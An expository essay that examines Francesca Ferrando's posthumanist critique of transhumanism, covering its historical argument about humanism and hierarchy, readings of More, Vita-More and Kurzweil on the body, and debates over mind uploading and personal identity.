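# Francesca Ferrando's critique of transhumanism

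## Who Ferrando is and what transhumanism and posthumanism mean

Francesca Ferrando (they/them) is a philosopher at New York University and a leading writer on posthumanism, which questions the traditional Western idea of what a human being is. Much of Ferrando's work compares posthumanism with transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing and limited intelligence through science and technology. People in both camps write about cyborgs, artificial intelligence and the future of the species, but Ferrando finds a deep disagreement between them. Transhumanists want to improve the human being as the Enlightenment described it, while posthumanists doubt that the Enlightenment's description is right.

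### The main texts

Ferrando came to the subject through feminist theory. According to the biography at New Books Network, they earned a master's degree in gender studies at Utrecht, in a programme directed by the posthumanist philosopher Rosi Braidotti, and a doctorate in philosophy at Roma Tre University. This training shows in how often Ferrando asks which humans a writer means by "the human".

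Ferrando's doctoral thesis, *The Posthuman*, already contains most of the critique of transhumanism. In the historical part, Ferrando quotes and criticizes individual sentences from transhumanist authors such as Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Ray Kurzweil. In the empirical part, Ferrando reports on a questionnaire about gender and artificial intelligence answered by more than a hundred students and researchers in an engineering department.

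Ferrando (2013) then published a short article in the journal *Existenz*, *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, which distinguished the movements that share the word "posthuman". In about a page, Ferrando argued that transhumanists keep too much of humanism, write about a generic human who never existed, and expect too much of technology. In *Philosophical Posthumanism*, Ferrando (2019) extended the critique by setting out what should replace the humanist picture. Ferrando organized the book around three questions: what philosophical posthumanism is, which "human" the posthuman comes after, and whether humans have always been posthuman.

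*The Art of Being Posthuman* (Polity, 2023) is a different sort of book. Rozzoni's (2024) review in the *Journal of Posthumanism* treated it as proof that the field keeps finding new forms. The contents list on Wiley-VCH's page has eight "meditations", on subjects from human evolution to ecology, and only one deals with technological enhancement. This sets the book apart from transhumanism, which is mainly concerned with enhancement.

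### Humanism, transhumanism and its currents

Humanism is the tradition, from the Renaissance and the Enlightenment, that puts human reason, freedom and progress at the centre. Ferrando objects to how humanists decided who was "human". In the thesis, Ferrando argues that they did so by contrast with a series of "others", among them women, non-Europeans, animals and automata, so the word came to denote a rank as well as a species.

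The Transhumanist Declaration of 1998, written by an international group and quoted by Ferrando, lists ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth as limits that people might overcome. Transhumanists' proposed means include regenerative medicine, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and mind uploading (the hypothetical copying or transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer). Their shared aim is human enhancement, which means using technology to raise human abilities above their usual level rather than to treat illness.

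Ferrando separates three currents and allows that others exist.

- Libertarian transhumanists, such as Ronald Bailey, regard the free market as the best guarantor of a right to enhancement.
- Democratic transhumanists, such as James Hughes, want equal access to enhancement, because otherwise it could become the privilege of those with money and power.
- Extropians follow Max More, whose principles are perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, an open society, self-direction and rational thinking.

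The differences matter for judging the critique. In the 2013 article, Ferrando warned that people who think about desirable futures only in terms of technology risk building a "classist and techno-centric movement", since a large part of the world's population is busy surviving. Hughes answers the objection about class by proposing to share the technology. But equal access does not address the other objection, that transhumanists reduce the question of human futures to technical progress, which Ferrando calls techno-reductionism.

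In *The Evolution Within Human*, a sympathetic review of the 2019 book, Mikoś (2021) points out that Ferrando's account also leaves out the anarchist transhumanists, who put their hopes in technology but want to abolish hierarchy and capitalism. If such people exist, a critic has to show that hierarchy is part of each current of transhumanism rather than assume it.

### Philosophical posthumanism in three parts

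Posthumanists drew on postmodern philosophy, feminism and the study of race, colonialism and disability. Ferrando distinguishes their own philosophical posthumanism from critical posthumanism, which literary critics developed, and cultural posthumanism, which came out of cultural studies. In the 2019 book, Ferrando defines philosophical posthumanism as a post-humanism, a post-anthropocentrism and a post-dualism.

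Post-humanism, with the hyphen, is criticism of the humanist idea of the human. Ferrando's clearest example is chattel slavery, in which owners bought and sold people as personal property. Anyone who writes about "humanity" as though it had always included everybody overlooks this.

Post-anthropocentrism means no longer judging everything from the standpoint of human interests. Ferrando's usual example is that humans belong to an ecosystem, and when they damage it they harm themselves along with everything else in it. A humanist could accept that argument out of concern for human welfare, but Ferrando also rejects speciesism, the privileging of some species over others, and adds that machines should not replace humans at the top of the hierarchy.

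Post-dualism is the rejection of dualism, which here means dividing the world into two opposed parts, such as mind and body, usually with one ranked above the other. For example, the opposition between human and machine poorly describes a person with an electronic pacemaker. In *Philosophical and mimetic posthumanism*, a published conversation (Ferrando and Lawtoo, 2024), Ferrando gives an example that involves no technology. Nobody would be the human they are without the microorganisms in their gut, so self and other are not clearly separate even within one body.

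These three parts are not equally developed. Thomas's otherwise admiring review, *Francesca Ferrando, 'Philosophical Posthumanism'*, found that post-anthropocentrism and post-dualism needed more development and specificity. That seems right, because post-humanism draws on a documented history of exclusion, while it is much harder to say what a post-dualist would do differently in a clinic or a parliament.

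Ferrando also keeps some distance from antihumanism, the position of thinkers such as Michel Foucault, who wrote that "man" was a recent invention and perhaps near its end. Ferrando argues in the thesis that nobody can leave humanism behind so easily, because posthumanists are human beings who write in human languages for human readers and bring humanist assumptions with them. Ferrando therefore prefers to take the humanist idea apart from within, while keeping a place for human agency.

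### Two meanings of "posthuman"

Much of the confusion between the movements comes from the word "posthuman". Transhumanists use it for a future being beyond the human, while posthumanists use it for a way of understanding what humans already are. Mikoś describes the difference as one of timing, since posthumanists think people can be posthuman now and transhumanists think they are still in transition.

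| | For transhumanists | For philosophical posthumanists |
|---|---|---|
| What the word names | A future being beyond the human | A way of understanding what humans already are |
| When it applies | After the present "transhuman" period | Now, and perhaps always |
| What has to change | Bodies and minds, through technology | The idea of the human |
| An example | A mind that runs on a computer | A person who sees their own body as home to many species |

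Even specialists use "posthuman" in both senses. Ferrando notes that the literary scholar Katherine Hayles did so in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). In a single passage, Hayles described a nightmare of posthumans who treat their bodies as fashion accessories and a dream of a posthuman who accepts being finite. The nightmare roughly matches the transhumanist sense, and the dream the posthumanist one. So a transhumanist who tells Ferrando that no posthumans exist yet is not contradicting Ferrando's views.

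### Technology: Heidegger and Haraway

Ferrando's view of technology begins with Martin Heidegger's essay "The Question Concerning Technology" (1953). Heidegger described technology as "a way of revealing", meaning that it governs how things show up for people. He drew this idea from the Greek word *technē*, which was linked to *poiēsis*, bringing something forth, and *epistēmē*, knowing. Most people, he observed, instead regard technology as a means to an end and conclude that the task is to master it. Modern technology also reveals things, but narrowly, as sources of energy that people can extract and store. A stretch of land, for example, shows up as a coal-mining district. Heidegger called this narrowing "Enframing". The danger, in Heidegger's account, is that people come to see everything, and eventually themselves, as stock waiting for use.

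Ferrando suggests that transhumanism, with its emphasis on reason, progress and mastery, might be a good example of what Heidegger feared. Ferrando's caution is sensible because Heidegger was writing about power stations and mines. Applying his concern to human bodies requires evidence from what transhumanists write about bodies.

Ferrando takes a reason not to recoil from machines from the biologist and feminist theorist Donna Haraway. In "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985), Haraway used the cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine, to describe people as they already were in the late twentieth century. The cyborg blurs the boundaries between human and animal, organism and machine, and the physical and the non-physical. Ferrando adds the boundary between technology and the self. Ferrando calls technology "a trait of the human outfit", as much a part of being human as language or upright walking.

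Technology is therefore neither a mere tool nor a saviour. In the thesis, Ferrando uses "techno-enchantment" to mean a near-religious faith that technology will bring salvation. The historian David Noble described this faith among technologists, and Ferrando also finds it in transhumanist rhetoric. Ferrando calls the opposite mistake, fearing technology as an alien "other" and rebelling against it, "neo-luddite". Ferrando also widens the term "technology" to include what Foucault called "technologies of the self", the practices by which people work on their own bodies, thoughts and conduct. This broader definition helps explain why Ferrando, a philosopher of technology, wrote a book of meditations.

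Ferrando's focus has since partly shifted. "I used to talk of technology in ontological terms," they say in the dialogue with Lawtoo, meaning in terms of what technology fundamentally is. Their priority now is who collects and sells people's data, along with gadgets that manufacturers design to become obsolete. These criticisms are more ordinary than the Heideggerian one and easier to test. Ferrando also asks for legal protection of users.

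### Why this is not a conservative critique

In the 2013 article, Ferrando writes that posthumanists and transhumanists share a view of the human as "non-fixed and mutable", and both accept technogenesis, the idea that humans and their technologies have developed together. Ferrando therefore cannot use, and does not want to use, the usual conservative argument that enhancement could spoil a fixed human nature. Ferrando is even willing to consider migration into space, but objects to the term "space colonization" because of the history associated with the word "colonization".

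Ferrando already believes that human nature has always changed and that spectacles and vaccines were once unnatural, so transhumanists don't answer the critique by making these familiar points. But having given up human nature as a standard, Ferrando needs another reason to prefer one future to another. They look for it in the history of who has counted as human and in the relations between humans and other beings.

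### Contact with transhumanists

Ferrando knows many of the people they criticise. Between October 2010 and January 2011 they did research at the University of Reading with Kevin Warwick, known for the experiments "Cyborg I" (1998) and "Cyborg II" (2002), and the thesis questionnaire came out of that work. According to Ferrando's web page *Projects & Community Building*, James Hughes and Natasha Vita-More gave the keynote talks at "Posthuman Futures", a symposium Ferrando organised at New York University in April 2016, and Warwick gave the keynote there in 2018. Since 2019 Ferrando has sat on the advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, a think tank whose board also includes Kurzweil. The Posthumans podcast page *Aubrey de Grey, Radical Life Extension in the Posthuman Era* announces a conversation Ferrando recorded at Princeton in November 2019 with Aubrey de Grey of the SENS Research Foundation.

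The respect is mutual. In *Francesca Ferrando on Philosophical Posthumanism*, which introduces an interview on a website about the technological Singularity, Danaylov (2021) called the 2019 book the best on transhumanism so far, "though admittedly posthumanist". Contact with transhumanists also changed Ferrando's text at least once. In a footnote to the thesis, Ferrando thanks Vita-More for pointing out that transhumanists value the body and want people to look after it, at least until other options arrive. In the main text, however, Ferrando still accuses transhumanists of devaluing the body.

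Ferrando's recent work leans towards "existential posthumanism", or posthumanism as a way of living. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) lists a talk on ecological awareness from October 2025, a keynote and a colloquium in India in January 2026, and a lecture in Pakistan in July 2026. Soeiro (2026) published an interview with Ferrando on the same theme in *Rivers of thought*. The thesis, the 2013 article and the 2019 book remain the texts to read for Ferrando's argument with transhumanists.

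### The kinds of evidence

In those texts Ferrando relies on four kinds of evidence, which differ considerably in strength. The first is the history of ideas. Ferrando traces present-day transhumanism back to Enlightenment humanism and, following the scholar Bradley Onishi, calls it "ultra-humanism". This history can show that transhumanism inherited humanist ideas, but not that those ideas are bad. The second is close reading of More, Vita-More and Kurzweil, which identifies assumptions in particular sentences, though the movement is so varied that some transhumanists can always reject a given sentence. The third is the Reading questionnaire, which sampled one engineering department rather than the transhumanist movement. The fourth is technologies already in use, such as the pacemakers, prostheses and implanted chips with which Ferrando opens the 2019 book. These are the most solid evidence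 of the four, but also the furthest from uploaded minds and endless lives.

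## The argument from history: transhumanism as "ultra-humanism"

Ferrando sets out the historical argument most compactly in the 2013 article, and the thesis supplies most of the quotations behind it. It has four steps:

1. Transhumanists themselves say that they carry humanism further.
2. Humanists took over a hierarchy that ranked humans above animals, and the same hierarchy pushed women, slaves and others to the margins of the human.
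3. Transhumanists write about a generic human being and leave that history unexamined.
4. So they carry the hierarchy into the futures they plan.

### Heirs of the Enlightenment

Transhumanists openly trace their ideas to humanism. In a 1990 essay, Max More wrote that transhumanists share humanists' respect for reason and science, commitment to progress and interest in this life rather than an afterlife. In 1998, More added that transhumanists "take humanism further" by using science and technology to challenge human limits. James Hughes, in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), saw the Transhumanist Declaration as the moment when the movement embraced its continuity with the Enlightenment. Ferrando quotes all three passages in the thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a similar account in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), which starts well before the Enlightenment and then turns to Francis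 Bacon, who wanted to master nature through science to improve human life. It then names Newton, Locke, Kant and Condorcet as contributors to what Bostrom calls "rational humanism".

However, Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, writing on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, observes that leading transhumanists use their respectable humanist inheritance to legitimize their views. Claiming it therefore shows how they want others to see them, and is weaker evidence of what they think. *Humanism and Transhumanism*, an essay in The New Atlantis, accepts that transhumanism descends from humanism but denies that it is just one more humanism. It treats "trans" as the part of the word that matters, because transhumanists are willing to leave behind the human beings whom every earlier humanist cared about.

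Ferrando took the term "ultra-humanism" from Onishi (2010), a scholar of religion. In *Information, Bodies, and Heidegger*, Onishi divided writers on the posthuman into "ultra-humanists", who push the humanist project to extremes, and "post-humanists", who want to revise the humanist understanding of the human. Onishi's objection to the ultra-humanists is about mastery and about mind and body, whereas Ferrando's is about who has counted as human. In a footnote, Onishi ties "humanism" to Descartes's picture of the self as a mind that stands apart from the world and even from its own body. Onishi argues that transhumanists extend this picture when they describe a person as a pattern of information that a machine could store and rearrange. The person who hoped to master nature then becomes another thing to be stored. Ferrando can therefore draw on Onishi for the term and the diagnosis, but needs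 other support for the claim about hierarchy.

Whether the name fits depends on which humanism is meant. Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher in Rome who defends a form of transhumanism, made this point in an interview with Antonio and Nahra (2021). If humanism means relying on reason, Sorgner said, then transhumanism continues it and may even be a "hyper-humanism". If it means Descartes's and Kant's belief in an immaterial reason, transhumanists have broken with it, because most of them think reason evolved like everything else. Sorgner prefers the second reading. It is a fair answer to Onishi, who uses "humanism" in the Cartesian sense, but a weaker one to Ferrando, because someone can believe that reason evolved and still rank beings by how much of it they have.

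### The Great Chain of Being

The hierarchy Ferrando means is the Great Chain of Being, which pictures everything that exists on a single ladder descending from God. Ferrando traces it from Plato, Aristotle and the Old Testament to the eighteenth century, citing Arthur Lovejoy's classic 1936 study. In Ferrando's account, the hierarchy also shaped relations among humans, as sexist, racist and class prejudices put some people lower on the ladder than others. In the thesis, Ferrando compares human status to something that societies have "switched on and off". In Western history it stayed on for white, heterosexual men who owned property and conformed to the norms of the day.

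Bostrom's history contains good evidence for Ferrando's argument. It quotes the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola as a forerunner of transhumanism. Pico imagined God telling Adam that he could sink to "the lower, brutish forms of life" or rise to the divine orders. Transhumanists like the passage because it gives human beings no fixed place in the hierarchy, but Pico keeps the hierarchy, with animals near the bottom. Ferrando does not take the argument this far, but posthumans far more capable than us would occupy the upper ranks that once belonged to the angels.

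By Ferrando's own dates, however, the ladder is much older than humanism. Humanists inherited it, which raises the question of whether they needed it. Markus Wirtz, a philosopher at the University of Cologne, asks a similar question in *The Hidden Religious Dimension of Posthumanism* (2021), a commentary on Ferrando's 2019 book. Wirtz is not writing as a transhumanist, and agrees that posthumanism is the right philosophy for the present age. Wirtz also accepts the record of dehumanization, but doubts that exclusion belongs to the concept of the human. Exclusion may instead have been a serious mistake about who fell under the concept, which humanists could correct over time. Wirtz argues that feminist and postcolonial critics who attack humanists for racism and sexism depend on an inclusive idea of humanity, and would undermine their own criticism if they rejected it.

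Human rights are Wirtz's main example. Campaigners for women's equality, people of colour, LGBTQ people and liberation from colonial rule all appealed to a universal concept of the human, and individuals still need that concept to protect them against the state. Wirtz is open to rights for animals and robots but would rather create them separately than give up the concept on which human rights rest. History offers some support for Wirtz's argument. In the eighteenth century Condorcet, one of the Enlightenment thinkers on Bostrom's list, argued on humanist grounds for women's citizenship and against slavery.

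Ferrando has a partial answer. A footnote in the thesis discusses the Indian environmentalist Vandana Shiva, who works with people who still need others to recognize them as human. Ferrando notes, without objecting, that Shiva adopts humanist practices for strategic reasons. So a posthumanist can defend human rights in practice while doubting the philosophy behind them. That makes the disagreement with Wirtz smaller than it first looks. History won't settle the rest, because people used the concept of the human to exclude others for centuries and later to include them, and neither use shows what the concept essentially is.

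### Huxley and Pearce

The thesis gives two examples of transhumanists who, in Ferrando's reading, still give human beings a special status. One is the biologist Julian Huxley, whose 1957 essay "Transhumanism" is the closest early source for the modern use of the word. Huxley wrote that after a thousand million years of evolution the universe was becoming conscious of itself in "a few of us human beings". Ferrando calls this human exceptionalism and argues that later transhumanists mostly kept it.

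The passage only partly supports the reading. Huxley allowed that the same thing might have happened on other planets, and saying that only humans do cosmology need not mean ranking them above whales. But he also wrote of the species fulfilling its "real destiny", which is more than a statement of fact, and in writing "a few of us" he seems to rank people as well as species.

Huxley's views are a less certain guide to those of transhumanists today. Ferrando points out that Huxley expected "man" to remain man, whereas contemporary transhumanists expect some humans to turn into different species. Negro (2025), in *The Surprising Convergence of Transhumanism and Posthumanism*, finds a wider gap. Huxley hoped for social and spiritual development through education, and did not aim to break biological limits or conceive of a being beyond the human. We therefore can't treat Huxley's exceptionalism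 as representative of Max More's or Ray Kurzweil's.

The philosopher David Pearce is a better test. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposed to abolish suffering in humans, and then to extend the "circle of compassion" to other animals through genetic engineering and redesigned ecosystems. His slides *The Fate of the Meat World* begin with the Buddha's wish that everything alive be free from suffering. This doesn't look like a defence of human privilege. His website also carries a text from H+ Magazine that criticises ethics as "almost entirely anthropocentric" and argues for an impartial perspective that includes all sentient life.

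In a footnote, Ferrando objects that Pearce's plan gives human morals a primacy "rooted in humanistic exceptionalism". A passage by the posthumanist theorist Cary Wolfe, which Ferrando quotes elsewhere in the thesis, helps explain the objection. Wolfe argued that liberal humanists extend moral concern to new groups without questioning the human who decides which groups to include. On that view, Pearce can be generous to animals and still decide alone what is good for them. Nikola Danaylov, who recommends Ferrando's 2019 book, compares the plan to colonialism. Danaylov's list of topics from the interview with Ferrando includes why the Hedonistic Imperative is "merely a new version of the White Man's Burden", the old idea that Europeans had a duty to rule other peoples for their own good.

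The objection works best against some transhumanists' separate proposal that humans ought to "uplift" animals by raising their cognitive abilities. Hauskeller (2017) criticizes this idea in *How to Become a Post-Dog*. Anyone who wants to improve a dog by making it cleverer is measuring the dog against a human standard.

Pearce's central aim is harder to fault in this way. Colonized peoples could say what they wanted and rulers ignored them, whereas a wild animal eaten alive by parasites can't say anything. But its aversion to pain needs little interpretation, and leaving it alone is also a decision humans make by human morals. Using human morals can't in itself be the mistake, since Ferrando concedes that posthumanists also think and write as human beings. The remaining objection is to Pearce's confidence. The H+ Magazine text praises natural science for seeking a "view from nowhere", and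 Ferrando doubts that anyone has one. That doubt is a good reason to be very careful before redesigning an ecosystem, but it doesn't show that Pearce ranks humans above animals.

### The generic human

Transhumanism's descent from humanism proves little by itself. Chemistry descends from alchemy, but chemists don't believe in the philosopher's stone. Posthumanism has Enlightenment ancestors too. Negro, drawing on Hughes, reports the view that it is a humanist critique of humanism. If ancestry alone counted against transhumanists, it would also count against Ferrando. The argument therefore depends on whether transhumanists repeat humanism's fault now, and especially on Ferrando's claim that they present the human in a generic, "fit-for-all" way without a critical account of its history.

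The movement's official statements partly answer this. Humanity+'s *The Transhumanist Declaration* promises concern for the interests and dignity of all people and advocates "the well-being of all sentience", including animals and future artificial minds. Bostrom's history makes the same claim about sentient beings. So transhumanists don't openly endorse the old hierarchy. But Ferrando's claim is narrower, and the Declaration tends to support it. "All people around the globe" is a very generic description, and one can promise to include everybody without asking why earlier promises of this kind failed. In the 2013 article, Ferrando also criticizes thinkers who embrace "exotic" differences, such as robots and aliens, to avoid dealing with differences among humans. Ferrando meant people drawn to posthumanism, but the criticism also fits the Declaration, which mentions artificial intellects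 but never race or sex.

Hughes is the main counterexample. *Problems of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2010) appeared in January 2010, before Ferrando's thesis and the 2013 article. In it, Hughes announced a series of essays on the problems that transhumanists had inherited from the Enlightenment, including the conflicts between liberal democracy and rule by technical experts, and between moral universalism and relativism. Hughes also wanted to examine the links between technological utopians, eugenics and totalitarianism, and to take seriously the charge that promises of technical fixes distract people from present injustice. In a later essay, Hughes wrote that the scientific worldview gives no support to the belief that progress is inevitable. In the thesis, Ferrando describes transhumanists as placing an "uncritical emphasis" on rationality, progress and optimism, but this is not true of Hughes.

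It may be true of many others. In its report on a 2010 transhumanist conference at Harvard, The New Atlantis summarized Hughes as saying that transhumanists don't usually realize how many of their debates repeat Enlightenment ones, and that they have a responsibility to learn about them. Hughes, himself a transhumanist, was making a point close to Ferrando's, but he was mainly talking about unresolved conflicts between ideas, while Ferrando is asking about the people those ideas left out.

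Hughes would still resist Ferrando's conclusion. In the 2010 essay, he separates criticisms that start outside the Enlightenment, such as the fear that enhancement threatens the soul, from arguments within it. Some critics accuse transhumanists of anthropocentrism because they base moral standing on particular kinds of intelligence and feeling, and Hughes calls this "an intra-Enlightenment argument". He was not replying to Ferrando, but a critic like Ferrando who objects to unjust rankings may likewise be asking for a more consistent Enlightenment rather than an alternative to it. In a comment at The New Atlantis answering a different critic, Hughes defended Enlightenment values by their results, arguing that they are the basis of a society with more happiness, wisdom and peace than its alternatives. To rebut that defence with the history of exclusion, Ferrando would have to show that the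 exclusions outweigh the benefits or that the benefits depend on the exclusions.

The most concrete case of an unexamined history is the phrase "space colonization", which Ferrando often finds in transhumanist writing. The wording matters to Ferrando because how people imagine a future affects how they bring it about. The phrase is still in use. *Positive Cosmic Redundancy Principle and the Moral Value of Becoming a Multiplanetary Species* (Lo Sapio, 2026), an article in the IEET's journal, lists it as the first keyword and opens with "humankind" pushing beyond settled environments in search of resources and out of curiosity. Only some people did this, and they often arrived where others already lived, so "humankind" here is the generic human that Ferrando criticizes.

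Ćirković (2026), in *We the Living*, defends this way of speaking, though against critics of space advocacy in general. Ćirković argues that the "we" of space advocates refers to humankind as a species, which is a scientific reality, and that critics are wrong to stigmatize people for using it. "We" is the correct word for who is at risk from an asteroid large enough to kill everyone, but a poor word for who would own a settlement on Mars or decide who may live there. Still, the word "colonization" alone is weak evidence that transhumanists will reproduce an old hierarchy, since nobody lives on Mars and biologists use the same word for plants that spread to a new island.

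### Whether the hierarchy survives

Sorgner disputes the argument's conclusion that transhumanists keep humans at the top. In *Entering the Intellectual Discourses on "On Transhumanism"*, he replies to another scholar's summary rather than to Ferrando's text. That summary attributes the charge of anthropocentrism to Rosi Braidotti, Wolfe and Ferrando. Sorgner argues that if transhumanism were anthropocentric at its core, every transhumanist would have to be anthropocentric. But he, Pearce and Hughes want some animals to have the moral status of persons, and he thinks some embodied AI systems might qualify as well. He concedes that Steve Fuller, a transhumanist who makes rationality morally decisive, is anthropocentric.

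This reply refutes a claim about all transhumanists. Ferrando's wording is open to it, because Ferrando writes without qualification in the 2013 article that transhumanism "holds a humanistic and human-centric perspective". A few exceptions would not refute a claim about what most transhumanists tend to assume.

Sorgner's replacement for the line between humans and animals is more troubling from Ferrando's point of view. Sorgner writes that granting personhood to animals usually implies that some human beings are not persons, and proposes several levels of personhood, with more respect for beings that have a greater capacity to suffer. Sorgner calls personhood a useful fiction, intended to guard against paternalism and totalitarianism. But the levels still form a hierarchy in which some humans rank below some animals. The proposal avoids the charge of anthropocentrism but is still open to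 Ferrando's older worry about who decides which humans count.

Wirtz and Sorgner both point out that people can divide things into two groups without ranking them. Wirtz then asks whether Ferrando has created a "hyper-dualism" of their own between an exclusive, discriminatory humanism and an inclusive posthumanism. Wirtz suggests that moving from the first to the second resembles a religious conversion. Ferrando has some defence, having warned in the thesis that humanist assumptions are hard to erase. But in the conclusion of the 2013 article, Ferrando contrasts a human-centred transhumanism with a non-hierarchical posthumanism and clearly prefers the second.

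Negro thinks that the two schools are less opposed than this. He compares them to species that evolve similar features separately, as birds and bats both evolved wings. Both schools were responding to the collapse, after Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, of the belief that humans stand at the centre of things. He finds transhumanists ambiguous on anthropocentrism because they think constantly about humanity, yet predict in their FAQ that superintelligence will deal human-centred worldviews "a heavy blow". He concludes that the two positions are compatible, since a person with greatly enhanced abilities who also understood themselves as embodied, hybrid and dependent on their surroundings would be posthuman in both senses. Negro cites Ferrando without arguing against them, and his example doesn't answer Ferrando's main complaint, because a society could still rank such people above everyone else,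 whatever they believed about themselves.

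## The argument from transhumanist writings: bodies, mind uploading and the Singularity

Negro's ideal posthuman is highly enhanced but still thinks of itself as a body. Ferrando doubts that leading transhumanists think this way. In the thesis, Ferrando examines a few sentences about the body by Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Ray Kurzweil, and concludes that transhumanists generally keep the old dualism of mind and body. On this view, the mind is the real person and the body is equipment the mind can replace.

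### Three readings

In 1993, More supplied a key term, "morphological freedom", which he defined as the ability to alter one's bodily form at will, by means such as surgery, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and uploading. Ferrando cites the definition to show that transhumanists see biology as the battlefield of progress. The definition oddly applies the same freedom to surgery, which changes a body, and to uploading, which would do without the original body altogether.

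Ferrando spends longer on Primo Posthuman, a design for a future body that Vita-More began in the 1990s. Ferrando credits her with "a visionary mind" but objects to her wording. In 2004, Vita-More wrote that the bonds tying us to nature's "accidental design" were dissolving, and Ferrando points out that this separates "we" from nature. Vita-More also drew up a table comparing the ordinary human body with her prototype. In the table, the human body has a limited lifespan and "legacy genes" and "wears out", while the prototype is ageless, with replaceable genes and upgrades. The table lists gender as "restricted" in the human body and changeable in the prototype, but does not mention race.

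The third passage comes from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil predicted that we would still have human bodies, but that they would become "morphable projections of our intelligence". Software-based humans would extend far beyond the "severe limitations" of humans today. Ferrando finds dualism in the pronouns, since "we" refers to the mind and "they" to the body, and interprets the "severe limitations" as the flesh.

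Kurzweil's passage is the best evidence of the three, because in it the body becomes something like a display that the intelligence controls. But pronouns are weak evidence of dualism. People can say "my back hurts" without believing that mind and body are separate, and English has few other ways to say it. Kurzweil could also have meant slow thinking and poor memory when he wrote of limitations. Ferrando criticizes transhumanists for describing embodiment as an "outfit" that people can reshape, yet also calls technology a trait of "the human outfit". Since even a critic uses the metaphor, the charge of dualism needs better support than word choice.

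### Why bodies have histories

Ferrando also complains that Vita-More's table leaves out the body's history. The body in the table has no ancestors, skin colour or place of birth, and Ferrando asks how "the histories and herstories of the historical human body" will affect the posthuman future. How people live in their bodies depends partly on how others have treated bodies like theirs. Someone who designs a supposedly neutral body must still choose its features, and will probably choose whatever seems normal to them. A small example from present medicine is the pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that measures blood oxygen and overestimates it more often in patients with darker skin.

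Vita-More is more aware of this than her table suggests. In *Contested Culture* (2013), published in the same issue of *Existenz* as Ferrando's article, she criticizes the idea of the "normal" body as a set of universals developed by the Western world. She also names oppressive social hierarchies among the risks on the way to a transhuman future. In *Intellectual Coherence in a Complex World* (2026), she describes Primo Posthuman as a speculative model meant to provoke reflection, not a prediction or a prescription. Omitting race is therefore less serious than it would be in a plan, though a model meant to make people reflect on bodies seems a good place to raise it. In the same essay, she responds to the complaint that transhumanists are white male elitists by saying that the movement judges ideas and not the identities of those who propose them. This is a sensible rule for judging arguments,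 but Ferrando is asking about the body being designed.

Ferrando's concern with embodiment owes much to Hayles, who in *How We Became Posthuman* criticized writers on cybernetics for telling stories in which information needed no body. Hayles wanted people to use information technologies without "fantasies of unlimited power and disembodied immortality". In a later essay that Ferrando also quotes, Hayles acknowledged that there are many visions of transhumanism, not all of which depend on the assumption she had criticized. Of these, mind uploading comes closest to what she feared.

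### What uploading would require

To upload a mind, technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and the connections between them. They would use the scan to build a model of how the cells affect one another. They would then run the model on a computer, presumably connected to a robot or a simulated world so that the resulting mind could perceive and act. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, also describes a slower method, in which artificial components gradually replace a person's nervous system.

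Nobody has done either with a human brain. In 2024, FlyWire scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion. Such a diagram also covers only the scanning step, since it doesn't show how the connections change as the animal learns. In her 2026 essay, Vita-More still calls uploading "only one speculative pathway among many", and adds that many transhumanists approach it critically.

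Ferrando's charge of dualism runs together three claims that a believer in uploading might make:

- **Substance dualism:** the mind is a separate, non-physical thing, as Descartes thought.
- **Functionalism:** a mind is something that a physical system does, so the same mind could run on different hardware.
- **Devaluation:** the body is a mere limitation, and we would lose nothing important by leaving it.

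None of the passages Ferrando quotes supports substance dualism. Kurzweil's phrase "software-based humans" is good evidence of functionalism, and his "severe limitations" and Vita-More's "wears out" are some evidence that they devalue the body.

In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More writes that unnamed critics who call believers in uploading dualists are "confusing dualism with functionalism". Functionalists define a belief or desire by its causal role, meaning the perceptions and thoughts that produce it and the further thoughts and behaviour it produces. On this view, silicon could play that role as well as neurons could, but something physical must always play it. More reports that most transhumanists accept some version of functionalism, while a few think the self is tied to the present human form. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, an encyclopedia entry on the anthropology of the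 movement, describes the shared idea as a belief that the mind is reducible to information.

More's reply successfully rebuts the label "Cartesian", which Ferrando uses in the thesis, although a footnote there on uploading is more careful and mentions only the "risks" of dualism and mechanism. But Ferrando's idea of dualism is broader than Descartes's, and functionalists can also divide a person in two and rank one part above the other. Someone might believe that the mind is entirely physical and still care only about the pattern, not the flesh.

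But functionalists don't have to think this way. They define a mind partly by its perceptions and behaviour, so they can hold that hormones, limbs and perhaps even gut bacteria carry out some of its functions. A faithful emulation of a supposedly disembodied mind would then have to include much of the body.

### Would the upload be you?

The philosopher Eric Olson raises a different difficulty, which doesn't depend on how much anyone values the body. In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, he supposes for the sake of argument that a computer could support a conscious person with your memories and character. But uploaders also promise that this person would be you, and Olson doubts that transferring information could achieve this.

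If the technicians send your scan to two computers instead of one, two people wake up. They can't both be you, because one person can't be two people, and each has an equal claim to be you, so it seems that neither is. A single upload follows the same procedure, so it is hard to see how you could survive that either.

Philosophers often answer that you survive as long as there is only one copy. Olson finds this arbitrary, since the second upload has no effect on the first and shouldn't be able to end your existence. The rule also has the alarming result that if the scan leaves your brain unharmed, neither the person in the computer nor the one getting up from the scanner would be you, because both would be psychologically continuous with you.

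In Olson's other example, two societies own copies of a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein made shortly before his death. The Austrians want to bring back Wittgenstein himself, while the British want only a replica, to spare the real man a traumatic interrogation about his work. Both would have to do exactly the same thing. If uploading worked as transhumanists hope, there would be no difference between reviving a person and making a copy, but Olson takes it as obvious that there is one.

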